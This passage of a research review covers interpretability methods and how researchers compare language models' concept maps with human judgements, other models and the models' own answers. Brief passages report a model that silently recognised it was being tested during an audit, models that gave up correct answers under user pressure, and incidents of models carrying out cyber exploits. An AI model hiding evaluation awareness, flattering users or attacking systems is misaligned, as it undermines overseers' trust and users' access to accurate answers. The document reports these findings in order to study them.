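SAEs may also be unnecessary. Researchers turned to them because individual neurons, the entries of the long vector inside an MLP layer, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. But Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that these neurons form a set of features as sparse as an SAE's.

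Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of neurons had one main job, with each neuron's positive and negative activity counted separately, and another 7 per cent or so had two related jobs. In a 2023 study of a small one-layer model, by contrast, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata presents the title's claim as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

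Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, multiplied by its activation, so researchers can compare these vectors as they would an SAE's features. Neurons have a practical advantage for mapping because the list of them doesn't depend on a dictionary size or a second round of training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods.

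The leading research teams have meanwhile changed their goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, where much of the early work on SAEs took place. The team had mainly aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully by breaking models into interpretable components, but this has proved difficult. The team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

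Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what safety work needs now. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. The team also has to investigate incidents where models behaved badly, including cyber exploits against real people and systems. Neither reason makes SAEs useless, and Goodfire still values them for breaking a model into features at scale.

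*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that describes hidden states in ordinary language. One copy of a language model learns to turn a hidden state into text, and another learns to turn the text back into the hidden state. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test but did not mention this in its answer. The researchers checked these cases with other methods, which is necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions. The tool describes one hidden state at a time and has no fixed list of features, so it cannot replace a map of how concepts relate.

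## Comparing a model's map with human concepts and with other models

Researchers often check a map by comparing it with human judgements or with another model's map. A match with human judgements is easier to interpret if you know how the judgements were collected and how closely people agree with one another.

### Human yardsticks

The simplest human benchmark is a list of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* uses one such list, SimLex-999. But raters have to decide for themselves which kind of similarity matters.

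The odd-one-out task makes this easier. A person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. In an example from *VICE* (2022), the objects are a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who picks the flamingo has judged the suit and the car to be the most similar pair. The third object provides a context, so the same pair may seem alike in one triplet and different in another. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) uses these contexts as a proxy for the many situations in which people encounter an object.

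Category norms record how typical each item is of its category. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and a good map of human concepts should reflect this.

Knowledge graphs, such as Wikidata, store facts as links between concepts. They represent collective knowledge rather than anyone's intuitions. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* found that, across four model families, bigger and better models organised concepts more like these graphs.

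The method used to measure conceptual structure can change how closely a model appears to match people. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated conceptual structure from lists of features, odd-one-out choices and pairwise ratings. The three methods gave similar structures for people but not for the language model, whose pairwise ratings accounted for less than half the variance in the human structure.

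### The noise ceiling

People disagree, so no map can predict all of their judgements. Suppose 100 people see the suit, flamingo and car, and 60 pick the flamingo, 30 the car and 10 the suit. The best possible prediction is "flamingo", which is right 60 per cent of the time. The noise ceiling is this best possible accuracy averaged over many triplets. For human judgements of the objects in THINGS, the ceiling is about 67 per cent and guessing gives 33 per cent, so a map that is right 60 per cent of the time is doing well.

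Some of the disagreement may reflect consistent differences between people, though, rather than noise. A cook and a botanist, for example, could reliably disagree about where tomatoes belong. A map that reaches the ceiling matches the most common answers, which may not be the answers of any one person.

### Maps from odd-one-out choices

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) gave the task to two models. ChatGPT-3.5 received the names and descriptions of objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. Each model judged the same 4.7 million triplets that 12,340 people had judged in an earlier study. These were only 0.44 per cent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the researchers used a statistical method to estimate the judgements for the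 rest.

The method gives each object a list of weights, none of them negative, and chooses the weights that best predict the judgements. For objects i, j and k with weight vectors x:

P(i and j are the most similar pair) = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / (exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ))

Suppose there were two dimensions, "animal" and "man-made", and the weights were (0, 1) for the suit, (0, 2) for the car and (2, 0) for the flamingo. The dot product is 2 for the suit and the car, and 0 for the other two pairs. The predicted probability that the flamingo is the odd one out is therefore e² / (e² + 2), or 0.79.

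Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the 66 found earlier for people. They then tested how well each set of dimensions predicted new choices by the model or people it came from. They estimated the highest accuracy possible for each model by checking how consistently it answered when asked the same question repeatedly.

| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Noise ceiling (%) | Accuracy as share of ceiling | Same, counting only the part above chance |
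|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7 | 65.1 | 87% | 74% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4 | 73.8 | 86% | 74% |
| People | 64.1 | 67.2 | 95% | 91% |

The paper reports the shares in the fourth column. They are inflated because guessing alone would score about half of each ceiling. After the correction for guessing in the last column, the dimensions miss about a quarter of what is predictable in each model's choices.

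The models' dimensions partly matched people's. Dimensions for animals, food and technology appeared in all three sets. Among ChatGPT-3.5's 66 dimensions, 31 had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's 66. A correlation of 0.4 means that two dimensions share only 16 per cent of their variance, though the paper calls these correlations strong. Only people had dimensions for red, white and black, and the models had narrower categories, such as frozen treats and livestock.

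The lack of colour in ChatGPT-3.5's map may partly reflect the task, since people saw photographs and the model read general descriptions. Du and colleagues found that the model's choices became more like people's when it was given descriptions of the particular images. But Gemini saw the photographs and still had no dimensions for red or black.

These are maps of the models' choices, and a map of the hidden states can look quite different. For 48 objects, the researchers compared similarities based on choices with cosines between vectors. The correlation was 0.55 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.38 in Qwen2-VL 7B. A model's choices can also be more human-like than its vectors. Qwen2-VL's choices had a correlation of 0.70 with people's, compared with 0.42 for its cosines. Its vectors came from the part of the model that processes images, before the language model, so later layers may account for some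 of the difference.

### Fine distinctions within categories

In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, Soffer and colleagues directly compared vectors from more than 40 models, of up to 72 billion parameters, with category norms. They digitised the norms, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, from three classic studies of the 1970s.

They first sorted each model's vectors with k-means, an algorithm that divides data into a chosen number of compact clusters, and set that number to the number of human categories. They then scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores at each model's best layer averaged about 0.55. BERT, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, which equals or beats models a hundred times its size. The paper also gives an average of about 0.45 for input embeddings, but this is hard to reconcile with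 its appendix, where no model listed scores above 0.29 on any of the three datasets.

The match within categories was much weaker. The researchers measured the cosine between each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated it with people's typicality ratings. For input embeddings, the correlations on the three datasets were 0.12 to 0.16 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.25 to 0.38 for BERT and 0.35 to 0.44 for word2vec. The layers that separated the categories best usually correlated less with the typicality ratings than the input embeddings did.

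Some of this weakness may come from the measurement. In many models, shared directions distort plain cosine similarities. Llama also splits the average item into about 2.2 tokens, whereas word2vec has one vector per word. However, Shani and colleagues found no link between token counts and their results.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) later found the same weak result for typicality in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They also replaced the cosine with the overlap between the sets of SAE features active on two words. In their main test, on Gemma 3 270M, this overlap had almost no correlation with human typicality in most categories, and it recovered the categories themselves no better than the model's ordinary vectors did. They then found that adding an adjective to a noun could make features disappear. For example, some of the features active on "shovel" may be inactive on the same word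 in "yellow shovel", even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

### Do models compress more than people?

Shani and colleagues also draw a broader conclusion, that models compress concepts efficiently while people keep "inefficient" categories that are richer in meaning. They score a set of categories as follows, where a lower score is better:

L = complexity + β × distortion

complexity = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c

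Here n is the number of items, n_c is the number in category c, and distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category. The researchers set β to 1. For every number of clusters they tried, the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories.

This comparison favours the models, because k-means searches for clusters with low distortion in the model's own space. Suppose a model's vectors were single numbers: trout 0, salmon 1, penguin 3 and robin 10. People would put the two fish in one group and the two birds in another, which gives a complexity of 1 and a distortion of 6.25, so L is 7.25. K-means would put the penguin with the fish and the robin in its own cluster, which gives a complexity of 0.81 and a distortion of 1.17, so L is 1.98. The human categories have the higher L only because this model puts penguins near fish. Even if the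 vectors were random, k-means would normally find clusters with less distortion than the human categories.

Other research suggests that some human categories are efficient. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) found that colour names in human languages are close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026), models repeatedly relearned and passed on made-up systems of colour names, which started out random. The systems became more efficient, as they do with people. Only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of trade-offs found in human languages, while the other leading models ended up with simple systems. Colour names may not be typical of all concepts, but these studies are evidence against the claim that human categories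 are inefficient in general.

It is also unclear whether compression is related to a model's ability. Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between L and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test (r = −0.20). But they had only 13 models, so a correlation would have had to be stronger than about ±0.55 to be significant. *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* (Conklin et al., 2026) used a different measure and found that how optimally a model compresses predicts its performance on many benchmarks.

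### Human concepts in a chess model

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report that the most human-like vectors in a chess model were the furthest from its best work, the opposite of what we might expect if human-like maps were better maps. The model is a transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves.

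They trained probes to detect six concepts that chess players use, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (well-protected squares for a knight deep in enemy territory). In layers 2 to 5, the better probes were up to about 85 per cent accurate. By layer 15, accuracy was typically 50 to 65 per cent (50 per cent is about chance), even though the deeper layers are the ones that turn the position into a strong move.

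Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a drift towards "alien" representations, but a simpler explanation is that the network drops some concepts after using them. Two of their three probes read only the position from which the model scores a move. The network could use a knight outpost to evaluate the move in an early layer, then keep only the evaluation there. The third probe read all positions, but it was the least accurate, so we can't conclude much from its failures. High accuracy in early layers is also hard to interpret, because those layers are close to the input and many of these concepts can be worked out from where the pieces stand. A comparison with probes trained on the raw board would show how much the network adds. Without interventions, we can't tell whether the network uses the concepts in any layer.

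The researchers also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start in shuffled positions. They describe a drop in accuracy of 10 to 20 per cent, but their detailed results show drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points. The model plays Chess960 at closer to an amateur level. Concepts were harder to read in this variant, which the model plays badly, but they were also harder to read in the layers nearest to its best moves.

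Human likeness is a poor general test of quality. Word2vec matches human judgements of typicality better than Llama 3.1 70B does, though it is far less capable. Human likeness matters when the goal is to predict people's judgements, or to find concepts that people and a model can both use.

### Agreement between models

Researchers can also compare models with one another. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that models become more alike as they improve because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that, under this hypothesis, images and texts are partial views of the same world. A good vision model and a good language model should therefore arrange things similarly even if they share no training data.

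The usual test gives about a thousand images to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then compares the two maps. Gröger and colleagues found that correcting for chance removed much of the trend in CKA but not in neighbour overlap. They proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

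*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison mixes two differences, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore added a global measure that ignores exact distances. It links all the items in each map into a network with the smallest possible total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that the two maps share.

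In the earlier example of dog, cat, car and truck, the tree built from Euclidean distances links dog to cat, dog to car, and car to truck. The tree built from human ratings has the same three links, so the overlap is perfect, even though people rated car and truck as very similar and their vectors are 10.2 apart.

Agreement on this tree, corrected for chance, also rose with the models' ability. You and colleagues conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree, so the new measure is partly local too.

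They then required the distances to match as well, by giving each shared link a weight:

weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the link's lengths in the two maps, after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the comparison stricter. As τ fell, agreement weakened and the upward trend flattened. But even the middle setting, τ = 0.01, is very strict. It gives a weight of 0.37 to two lengths that differ by 1 per cent, and almost none to lengths that differ by 20 per cent. The models' distances could therefore still be roughly alike, though they clearly aren't identical.

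There are also more basic objections. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers don't agree on what the models are supposed to be converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that such comparisons can't settle what a representation is about, and raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state occurs when a model is shown either a dog or a fox at dusk. The state could represent "dog", with occasional mistakes, or "dog or fox at dusk", with none. Finding the same pattern in a second model doesn't tell us which description is right.

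### The world or the training text

Two language models' maps may agree because both models have captured something about the world, or because they learned from largely the same text. These explanations overlap, since the world shapes what people write. For example, word embeddings arrange the months in a circle because of patterns in the text, and those patterns reflect the seasons.

The difference matters where the training text gives a misleading picture of the world. People often write "black sheep" and seldom mention that a sheep is white. If that led one model to place "sheep" too close to "black", other models trained on similar text would probably do the same, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the placement is accurate.

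Agreement between models is better evidence about the world when the models learned from different kinds of data. Gröger and colleagues compared language models with several families of vision models, including MAE and DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and CLIP, which also learned from captions. A language model's agreement with DINOv2 is therefore better evidence than its agreement with CLIP. But people chose which photographs to take and wrote the captions used in the test, so human interests could explain part of the match.

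Researchers can also compare models with people on concepts that text describes badly. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared human ratings of 4,442 words with ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models agreed closely with people on properties such as emotion, but less closely on the senses and movement. GPT-4 came closer to the human ratings than GPT-3.5, and the study links its gains to training on images. Another test is to change the text and see whether the map changes too, as Karkada and colleagues did with the months.

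### What agreement can validate

Checking whether a model's map agrees with human judgements is a useful test of the method. If a map of ordinary objects doesn't separate animals from tools, the researcher may have chosen a bad layer or distance measure. Agreement can also justify using the map in place of human ratings, at least for the kinds of concepts and judgements that were tested.

Agreement between models makes it less likely that a structure is an accident of one architecture or training run. Researchers can also use the average of other models' maps as a baseline to help identify what is specific to one model.

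Agreement with human concepts or with other models doesn't show that a map is faithful to the model it describes. Suppose a model treats whales as fish and answers questions accordingly. An accurate map of that model would put whales with fish, and a more human-like map would be less accurate. Researchers who pick the layer or correction that best matches human data may therefore hide the differences they want to find. If the goal is to describe the model, they should choose using some of the model's own answers, then test the map on others.

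## Testing the map against the model's own similarity judgements

The simplest test of a map's predictive validity is to ask the model which concepts are alike and compare its answers with the distances on the map.

Small models can fail this test even when their vectors match human judgements well. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) used 2,539 sets of three words for which people had judged which of two words was closer in meaning to the third. The study took each model's choice to be the word whose vector had the higher cosine similarity to the third word's vector. It also asked the assistant-trained models the question directly. The table gives the share of choices that matched the human majority for five of these models. Guessing would give 0.50, and the average person scored 0.82.

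| Model | Choice from vectors | Choice when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The vector scores are slightly inflated because they come from each model's best layer. Even so, an observer can clearly read human-like similarities from the smallest models' vectors, but those models' answers are no better than guesses. Only 4 per cent of the smallest Qwen's answers were in the wrong format, so misunderstood formatting instructions explain little of the gap.

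The two sets of choices from Llama 3.1 8B have equal scores, but they may not be the same choices. Each set differs from the human majority on 18 per cent of the items, so the two could differ from each other on as many as 36 per cent. To find out whether a model's map predicts its answers, researchers have to compare the two directly.

### Forced choice and free association

Schiekiera and colleagues made this comparison by testing eight open models, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 5,000 nouns. They used two tasks from psychology and ran over 17.5 million trials.

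In the forced-choice task, the researchers gave a model a cue word and 16 candidates, and the model picked the two most similar or closely related to the cue. For each cue, they randomly divided the other 4,999 nouns into 313 groups, so each noun was a candidate exactly once per cue. In the free-association task, they gave the model only the cue, and it produced five associated words. They repeated this 126 times per cue, with some randomness in the output.

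They then built a map from each set of answers. On these maps, two nouns are similar if they get similar answers, even if the model never picks one for the other. Suppose a model answers "cat" and "leash" for dog, "cat" and "forest" for wolf, and "engine" and "road" for truck. With one column for each possible answer, dog is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), wolf is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) and truck is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). The cosine similarity is 0.5 for dog and wolf, and 0 for dog and truck. Before calculating the cosines, the researchers replaced the counts with weights:

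weight(cue, answer) = max(0, log(P(cue, answer) / (P(cue) P(answer))))

P(cue, answer) is the share of all responses in which the model gave that answer to that cue. An answer that the model gives to almost every cue therefore gets little weight.

Finally, they used RSA and nearest-neighbour overlap to compare these maps and three others with maps of the models' mean-centred hidden states. The figures are averages over models, layers and four ways of presenting the words.

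| Compared with a model's hidden states | Correlation | Overlap of five nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The map built from a model's forced choices matches the map of its internal representations much better than FastText or BERT does. But the correlation between the two maps is 0.43, so they share only about 18 per cent of their variance. On average, they share just one of a noun's five nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.001 by chance.

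Some of the mismatch probably comes from the task. Each cue word appears with a given candidate in only one trial, and whether a model picks "cat" for "dog" depends on whether the other 15 candidates include "wolf" and "puppy" or only words like "tax" and "violin". Repeating the task with new groups of candidates would show how much the answers vary for this reason. The instructions also mix similarity with association, since their example answer for "dog" is "cat, leash", and a leash is associated with dogs but not similar to them.

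The weak result for free association also seems to come largely from the task. A model could answer with any word in its vocabulary, and its roughly 620 usable answers per cue contained only about 22 different words. Two cues therefore often share few answers, which makes their similarity hard to estimate. The gap between the tasks was widest for abstract nouns. The correlation for forced choice was about 0.3 higher for nouns to do with thought, feelings and attributes, but only 0.10 to 0.15 higher for foods, plants and animals. Forced choice is therefore the better task for testing a map of abstract concepts.

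Forced choices also differ consistently between models. Schiekiera and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the eight models had produced a noun's pattern of similarities. It was right 99.96 per cent of the time with forced choices and 58.7 per cent with free associations (guessing would give 12.5 per cent). But these differences may reflect habits of answering that are unrelated to a model's map.

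### What the answers add to other models' maps

Because models' maps resemble one another, a model's answers might match its own map no better than they match any other model's. Schiekiera and colleagues tested this with a regression that predicted how similar two nouns were in a model's hidden states. They fitted it on 4,000 nouns and tested it on pairs from the other 1,000.

The average R² was 0.569 with FastText, BERT and the other models' hidden states as predictors. Adding both the forced-choice and free-association answers raised it by 0.018, to 0.587. Forced choice alone added 0.022, and free association alone added 0.002. Forced choice did slightly better alone than with free association, which suggests that free association mostly added noise.

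The first three predictors left 0.431 of the variance unexplained, and forced choice accounted for about 5 per cent of that, a partial correlation of roughly 0.23. Partial correlation is symmetric, so the result also tests the map. Once we have the other models' maps, adding a model's own map only slightly improves our predictions of its forced choices. Most of the agreement between a model's map and its answers comes from structure that all eight models share.

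This doesn't contradict the correlation of 0.43, which measures all of the agreement, including the part that models share. Researchers can use both the shared and the model-specific parts to predict whether a model will treat two nouns as alike, but they need the specific part to claim that they have found something distinctive about one model. The evidence for that part is much weaker, and it depends on the method. Without mean-centring, the gain from forced choice fell from 0.022 to 0.004, but when the researchers averaged each noun's vectors over sentences, the gain from the answers reached 0.159 in Gemma 2 9B.

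### How the prompt changes the result

Three of the four ways of presenting a noun drew attention to it. One was a request for its meaning, and the other two were the instructions from the forced-choice and free-association tasks, without the candidates. The fourth averaged the noun's hidden states over 50 sentences from the web.

The layer that best matched the forced choices was about 30 per cent of the way through the model with the prompts that focused on the word, and about 72 per cent with averaged sentences. The average correlation over all layers was also lower for averaged sentences: 0.35, compared with 0.43 for the question about meaning and 0.46 for each set of task instructions. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that this is because averaging mixes senses and topics.

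Focusing on the word seems to make the map clearer in general, so the 0.46 from the forced-choice instructions may not mean that they put the model into the state it uses for that task. The free-association instructions also gave 0.46, and the match with FastText rose from 0.15 with averaged sentences to 0.21 with the other prompts.

The choice of prompt and layer can affect how well a map appears to predict a model's answers. In the early and middle layers, the maps' correlation with the models' forced-choice answers was 0.47 for word-focused prompts and 0.31 for averaged sentences. Testing only averaged sentences in those layers would therefore underestimate how well the maps match the models' behaviour.

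### Whether a model's answers agree with one another

A single map can match all of a model's answers only if those answers are consistent with each other. In 2023, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* questioned whether language models' answers are, using feature lists, choices between words and pairwise ratings for 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians.

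For people, the distances from one task explained 72 to 96 per cent of the variance in the distances from another, even though the feature data came from Dutch-speaking Belgians and the other data from Americans. For GPT-3, the ratings explained less than half the variance in either of its other two maps. The paper suggests that language models may lack the stable "core" of concepts that people have, because a model's vector for a word depends on the surrounding text.

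The results support at least as well the narrower conclusion that GPT-3 may have been bad at using the rating scale. Its feature answers and its choices between words shared 72 per cent of their variance, which equals the lowest human figure, and the disagreement came mainly from its numerical ratings. The human figures may also be higher than they would be for most lists of concepts, because tools and reptiles are so different that broad agreement is easy. The human maps from the choices and the ratings separated the two categories clearly but showed little structure within either.

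Later evidence is more favourable to models. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* used vectors from Llama 3 70B to predict people's similarity judgements, categories and ratings of particular features. This suggests a fairly stable structure, although the study did not predict the model's own answers.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), whose revised version includes GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, comes closest to a repetition on current models. The researchers asked eight models and 72 people to imagine 270 everyday situations involving 15 emotions and to rate each situation on 17 scales, such as how pleasant it was or how much effort it took. In a separate task, the models and people ranked the scales by how well each one distinguishes a given pair of emotions. The researchers then checked whether the highest-ranked scales were the ones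 on which the two emotions' ratings differed.

This time the models were more consistent than the people. The average correlation between the rankings and the ratings was 0.06 for people and 0.55 for the most consistent model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Part of the difference may arise because the human ratings combine people who consistently differ from one another, while each model's answers come from a single source. The study shows that not all language models are inconsistent between tasks, but its tasks and concepts differ from those of 2023, so it doesn't show that newer models would pass the original test. It also compares the two kinds of answers only with each other, not with a map of hidden states, which outsiders could make for only the four open models among the eight.

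### Similar maps with different behaviour

Two models can have similar maps and still behave differently. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) mapped 21 emotions, including "neutral", in 12 small models. Each model read short passages about someone feeling each emotion, and Jeong averaged the hidden states at the end of the passages. The maps of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, both with assistant training, correlated at 0.81.

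Qwen gave in to users' objections more often than Llama but followed their instructions less well. In ten conversations where a user insisted for five turns that a correct answer was wrong, Qwen gave up the answer in eight and Llama in two. When asked to follow rules such as "Respond in exactly 3 sentences", Qwen scored 0.61 out of 1 and Llama 0.85, counting only the rules that each was able to follow. Neither test of compliance involved harmful requests, which the term often refers to in AI safety. Jeong concludes that such differences in behaviour arise after the emotion representation, in how the model uses it.

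The result is a useful warning against inferring a model's temperament from its emotion map, but it is limited evidence about where the difference arises, because it rests on one pair of models and very few test items. A map of emotions also shows only how the emotions relate to one another. The two models could still differ in how strongly a state like "anxious" becomes active when a user pushes back, or in how that state affects the answer.

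The map also depends heavily on the method. Jeong also extracted emotion vectors while Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were writing stories. Changing eight details of this procedure, such as the number of prompts and the token position, gave maps of the same model that correlated at only 0.02 to 0.03. The 0.81 correlation between Qwen and Llama therefore holds for one procedure, in which both models read the same passages. Some of the agreement may come from the wording of those passages.

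*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found a similar result in a broader comparison, which measured the similarity of 14 models' hidden states on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA score was 0.951 on questions where two models gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same one, so a high CKA score does not guarantee matching answers. CKA also depends on the number of questions compared, which varied between the two conditions, so these scores do not establish that disagreement makes hidden states more alike. Untrained networks had a higher average score than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612).

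### Why similarity is an easy test

A similarity map has one number for every pair of concepts, and to answer a similarity question, the model ranks some of those pairs without having to combine facts or reason further. The forced-choice task is easier still because its candidates are random and most are unrelated to the cue, so even a rough map that only groups words by topic would often predict the right picks.

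The map and the answers can also agree because both reflect the same contexts in the training text. Poor agreement is therefore more informative than good agreement, as long as the model can do the task. The smallest Qwen model's answers are probably better evidence about its ability to handle the question than about its map.

Reasoning often depends on differences that a similarity score doesn't capture. Suppose a map puts "hot" next to "cold" because people write about both when they discuss the weather. If the model rates the two words as closely related, the map passes the test. But when someone asks the model whether to wear a coat, the answer depends on which word describes the day, and that can't be determined from the distance between them.

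## Testing the map against performance on reasoning tasks

The claim that a map predicts reasoning can mean either that models with a certain kind of map get higher scores (a model-level claim) or that a single model's map shows which questions that model will get right (an item-level claim).

Suppose the maps of three models have correlations of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with a reference map, and the models answer 50, 70 and 90 per cent of a test's questions correctly. The correlations predict the scores perfectly, but they may not show which half of the questions the weakest model gets wrong. Anyone who wants to use a map to anticipate a model's mistakes needs evidence about individual questions, but most of the published evidence relates maps to models' overall scores.

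### Maps that resemble a strong model's map

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* compares 67 open models, none of which had been trained as assistants. Each model does a reverse-dictionary task, in which it reads a description and supplies the word. The prompt contains examples such as "Earth's natural satellite ⇒ moon", then a new description and an arrow. The concept's vector is the hidden state at this last arrow in the second-to-last layer.

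The concepts were the objects in THINGS, and the examples came from a fifth of them. Llama 3 70B gave the right word 79.5 per cent of the time with one example in the prompt and 89.5 per cent with 24. Its map also became more stable, as its RSA correlation with the map from 120 examples rose from 0.80 to 0.97.

This map matched human judgements fairly well. Its similarities correlated at 0.776 with the SimLex-999 ratings, compared with 0.464 for FastText. On odd-one-out triplets, it agreed with people's choices 52.4 per cent of the time, which is 56 per cent of the way from guessing to the noise ceiling. FastText agreed 43.5 per cent of the time. The map did worst where people had chosen by colour or texture. These results measure only how well one model matches people, so they don't show that models with more human-like maps reason better.

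The researchers then measured how closely each model's map resembled that of Llama 3 70B. This similarity had a correlation of 0.83 with the models' average scores on multiple-choice tests of understanding and reasoning. The researchers conclude that models converge on a shared conceptual structure that predicts performance.

Model size and training data offer another explanation, since both could improve a model's scores and make its map more like a large, well-trained model's. The researchers combined the two into one measure and found that models with higher values tended to align better. Accuracy on the reverse dictionary task correlated at 0.915 with the number of parameters alone and at 0.870 with alignment, though the two figures may not cover the same models.

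The study does not report the correlation between alignment and test scores with model size and training data held constant. Under the partial correlation formula, the 0.83 correlation would fall to 0.11 if size and data had a correlation of 0.9 with both alignment and scores, but only to 0.67 if both correlations were 0.7. The supplement lists eleven models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters, so a comparison at roughly one size is possible, although their training data ranged from 180 billion to more than 15 trillion tokens.

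The choice of Llama 3 70B as the reference adds to the problem, because it was the largest model and the best at the reverse dictionary task. Models that did well on this task had similar maps, while the maps of models that did badly differed from these and from one another. Alignment with any strong model might therefore have predicted the scores.

The vectors also come from the arrow, just before the answer. If a model can't work out which word a description refers to, its vector there will probably reflect some other word. Alignment then partly measures how well the model does the reverse-dictionary task, and models that do well on one language test usually do well on others.

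The results for individual tests fit this explanation. All eight correlations were between 0.69 and 0.86, and the strongest was with the harder science questions in the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. CommonsenseQA had the weakest (0.69), and PIQA, a test of physical common sense, was also below average (0.80). We would expect these two tests of everyday knowledge to have the strongest correlations if a good map of everyday objects specifically helped models reason about such objects. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is uncertain, but it gives no evidence that object concepts play a special role.

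It is also unclear how many models the 0.83 covers. About half of those listed are copies saved during the training of three models, so they are not independent evidence. The confidence interval, from 0.70 to 0.92, is about as wide as expected from 34 models, so the figure may cover only the fully trained ones. The researchers caution that models do not necessarily use these representations when they generate text. The same group later examined whether they do, using interventions.

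### How widely the vectors spread

In *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) measured dispersion, a simpler property than a whole map. Dispersion is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) over all pairs in a set of vectors. They found that a model's final-layer vectors are more dispersed for passages it predicts well than for passages it predicts badly.

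They then tested whether dispersion is related to accuracy. They sorted questions by whether a model had answered them correctly, and drew groups of 100 questions in which the share answered correctly ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of 10. On MMLU, dispersion in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.080 to 0.140 as the share of correct answers increased, while the model's perplexity on the questions, a measure of how badly it predicts their text, stayed between 4.42 and 4.53. A curve fitted on part of the data could estimate accuracy on the remaining questions from their dispersion, with an average error of 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points, depending on the model.

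This looks like an item-level result, but a single question has no dispersion, so the prediction is about groups. The eleven groups also contain less evidence than they seem to. If a fraction f of a group's answers is right, its dispersion is approximately

f² × D(right, right) + 2f(1 − f) × D(right, wrong) + (1 − f)² × D(wrong, wrong)

where D is the average distance between questions of the two kinds. For Llama 3.1 8B, D is 0.140 between two questions with right answers and 0.080 between two with wrong answers. The half-and-half group implies a value of 0.127 for mixed pairs. The formula then gives 0.098 for the group with 20 per cent correct and 0.133 for the group with 80 per cent, and the measured values are 0.098 and 0.134. The whole curve therefore follows from the fact that questions the model gets right lie farther apart than questions it gets wrong.

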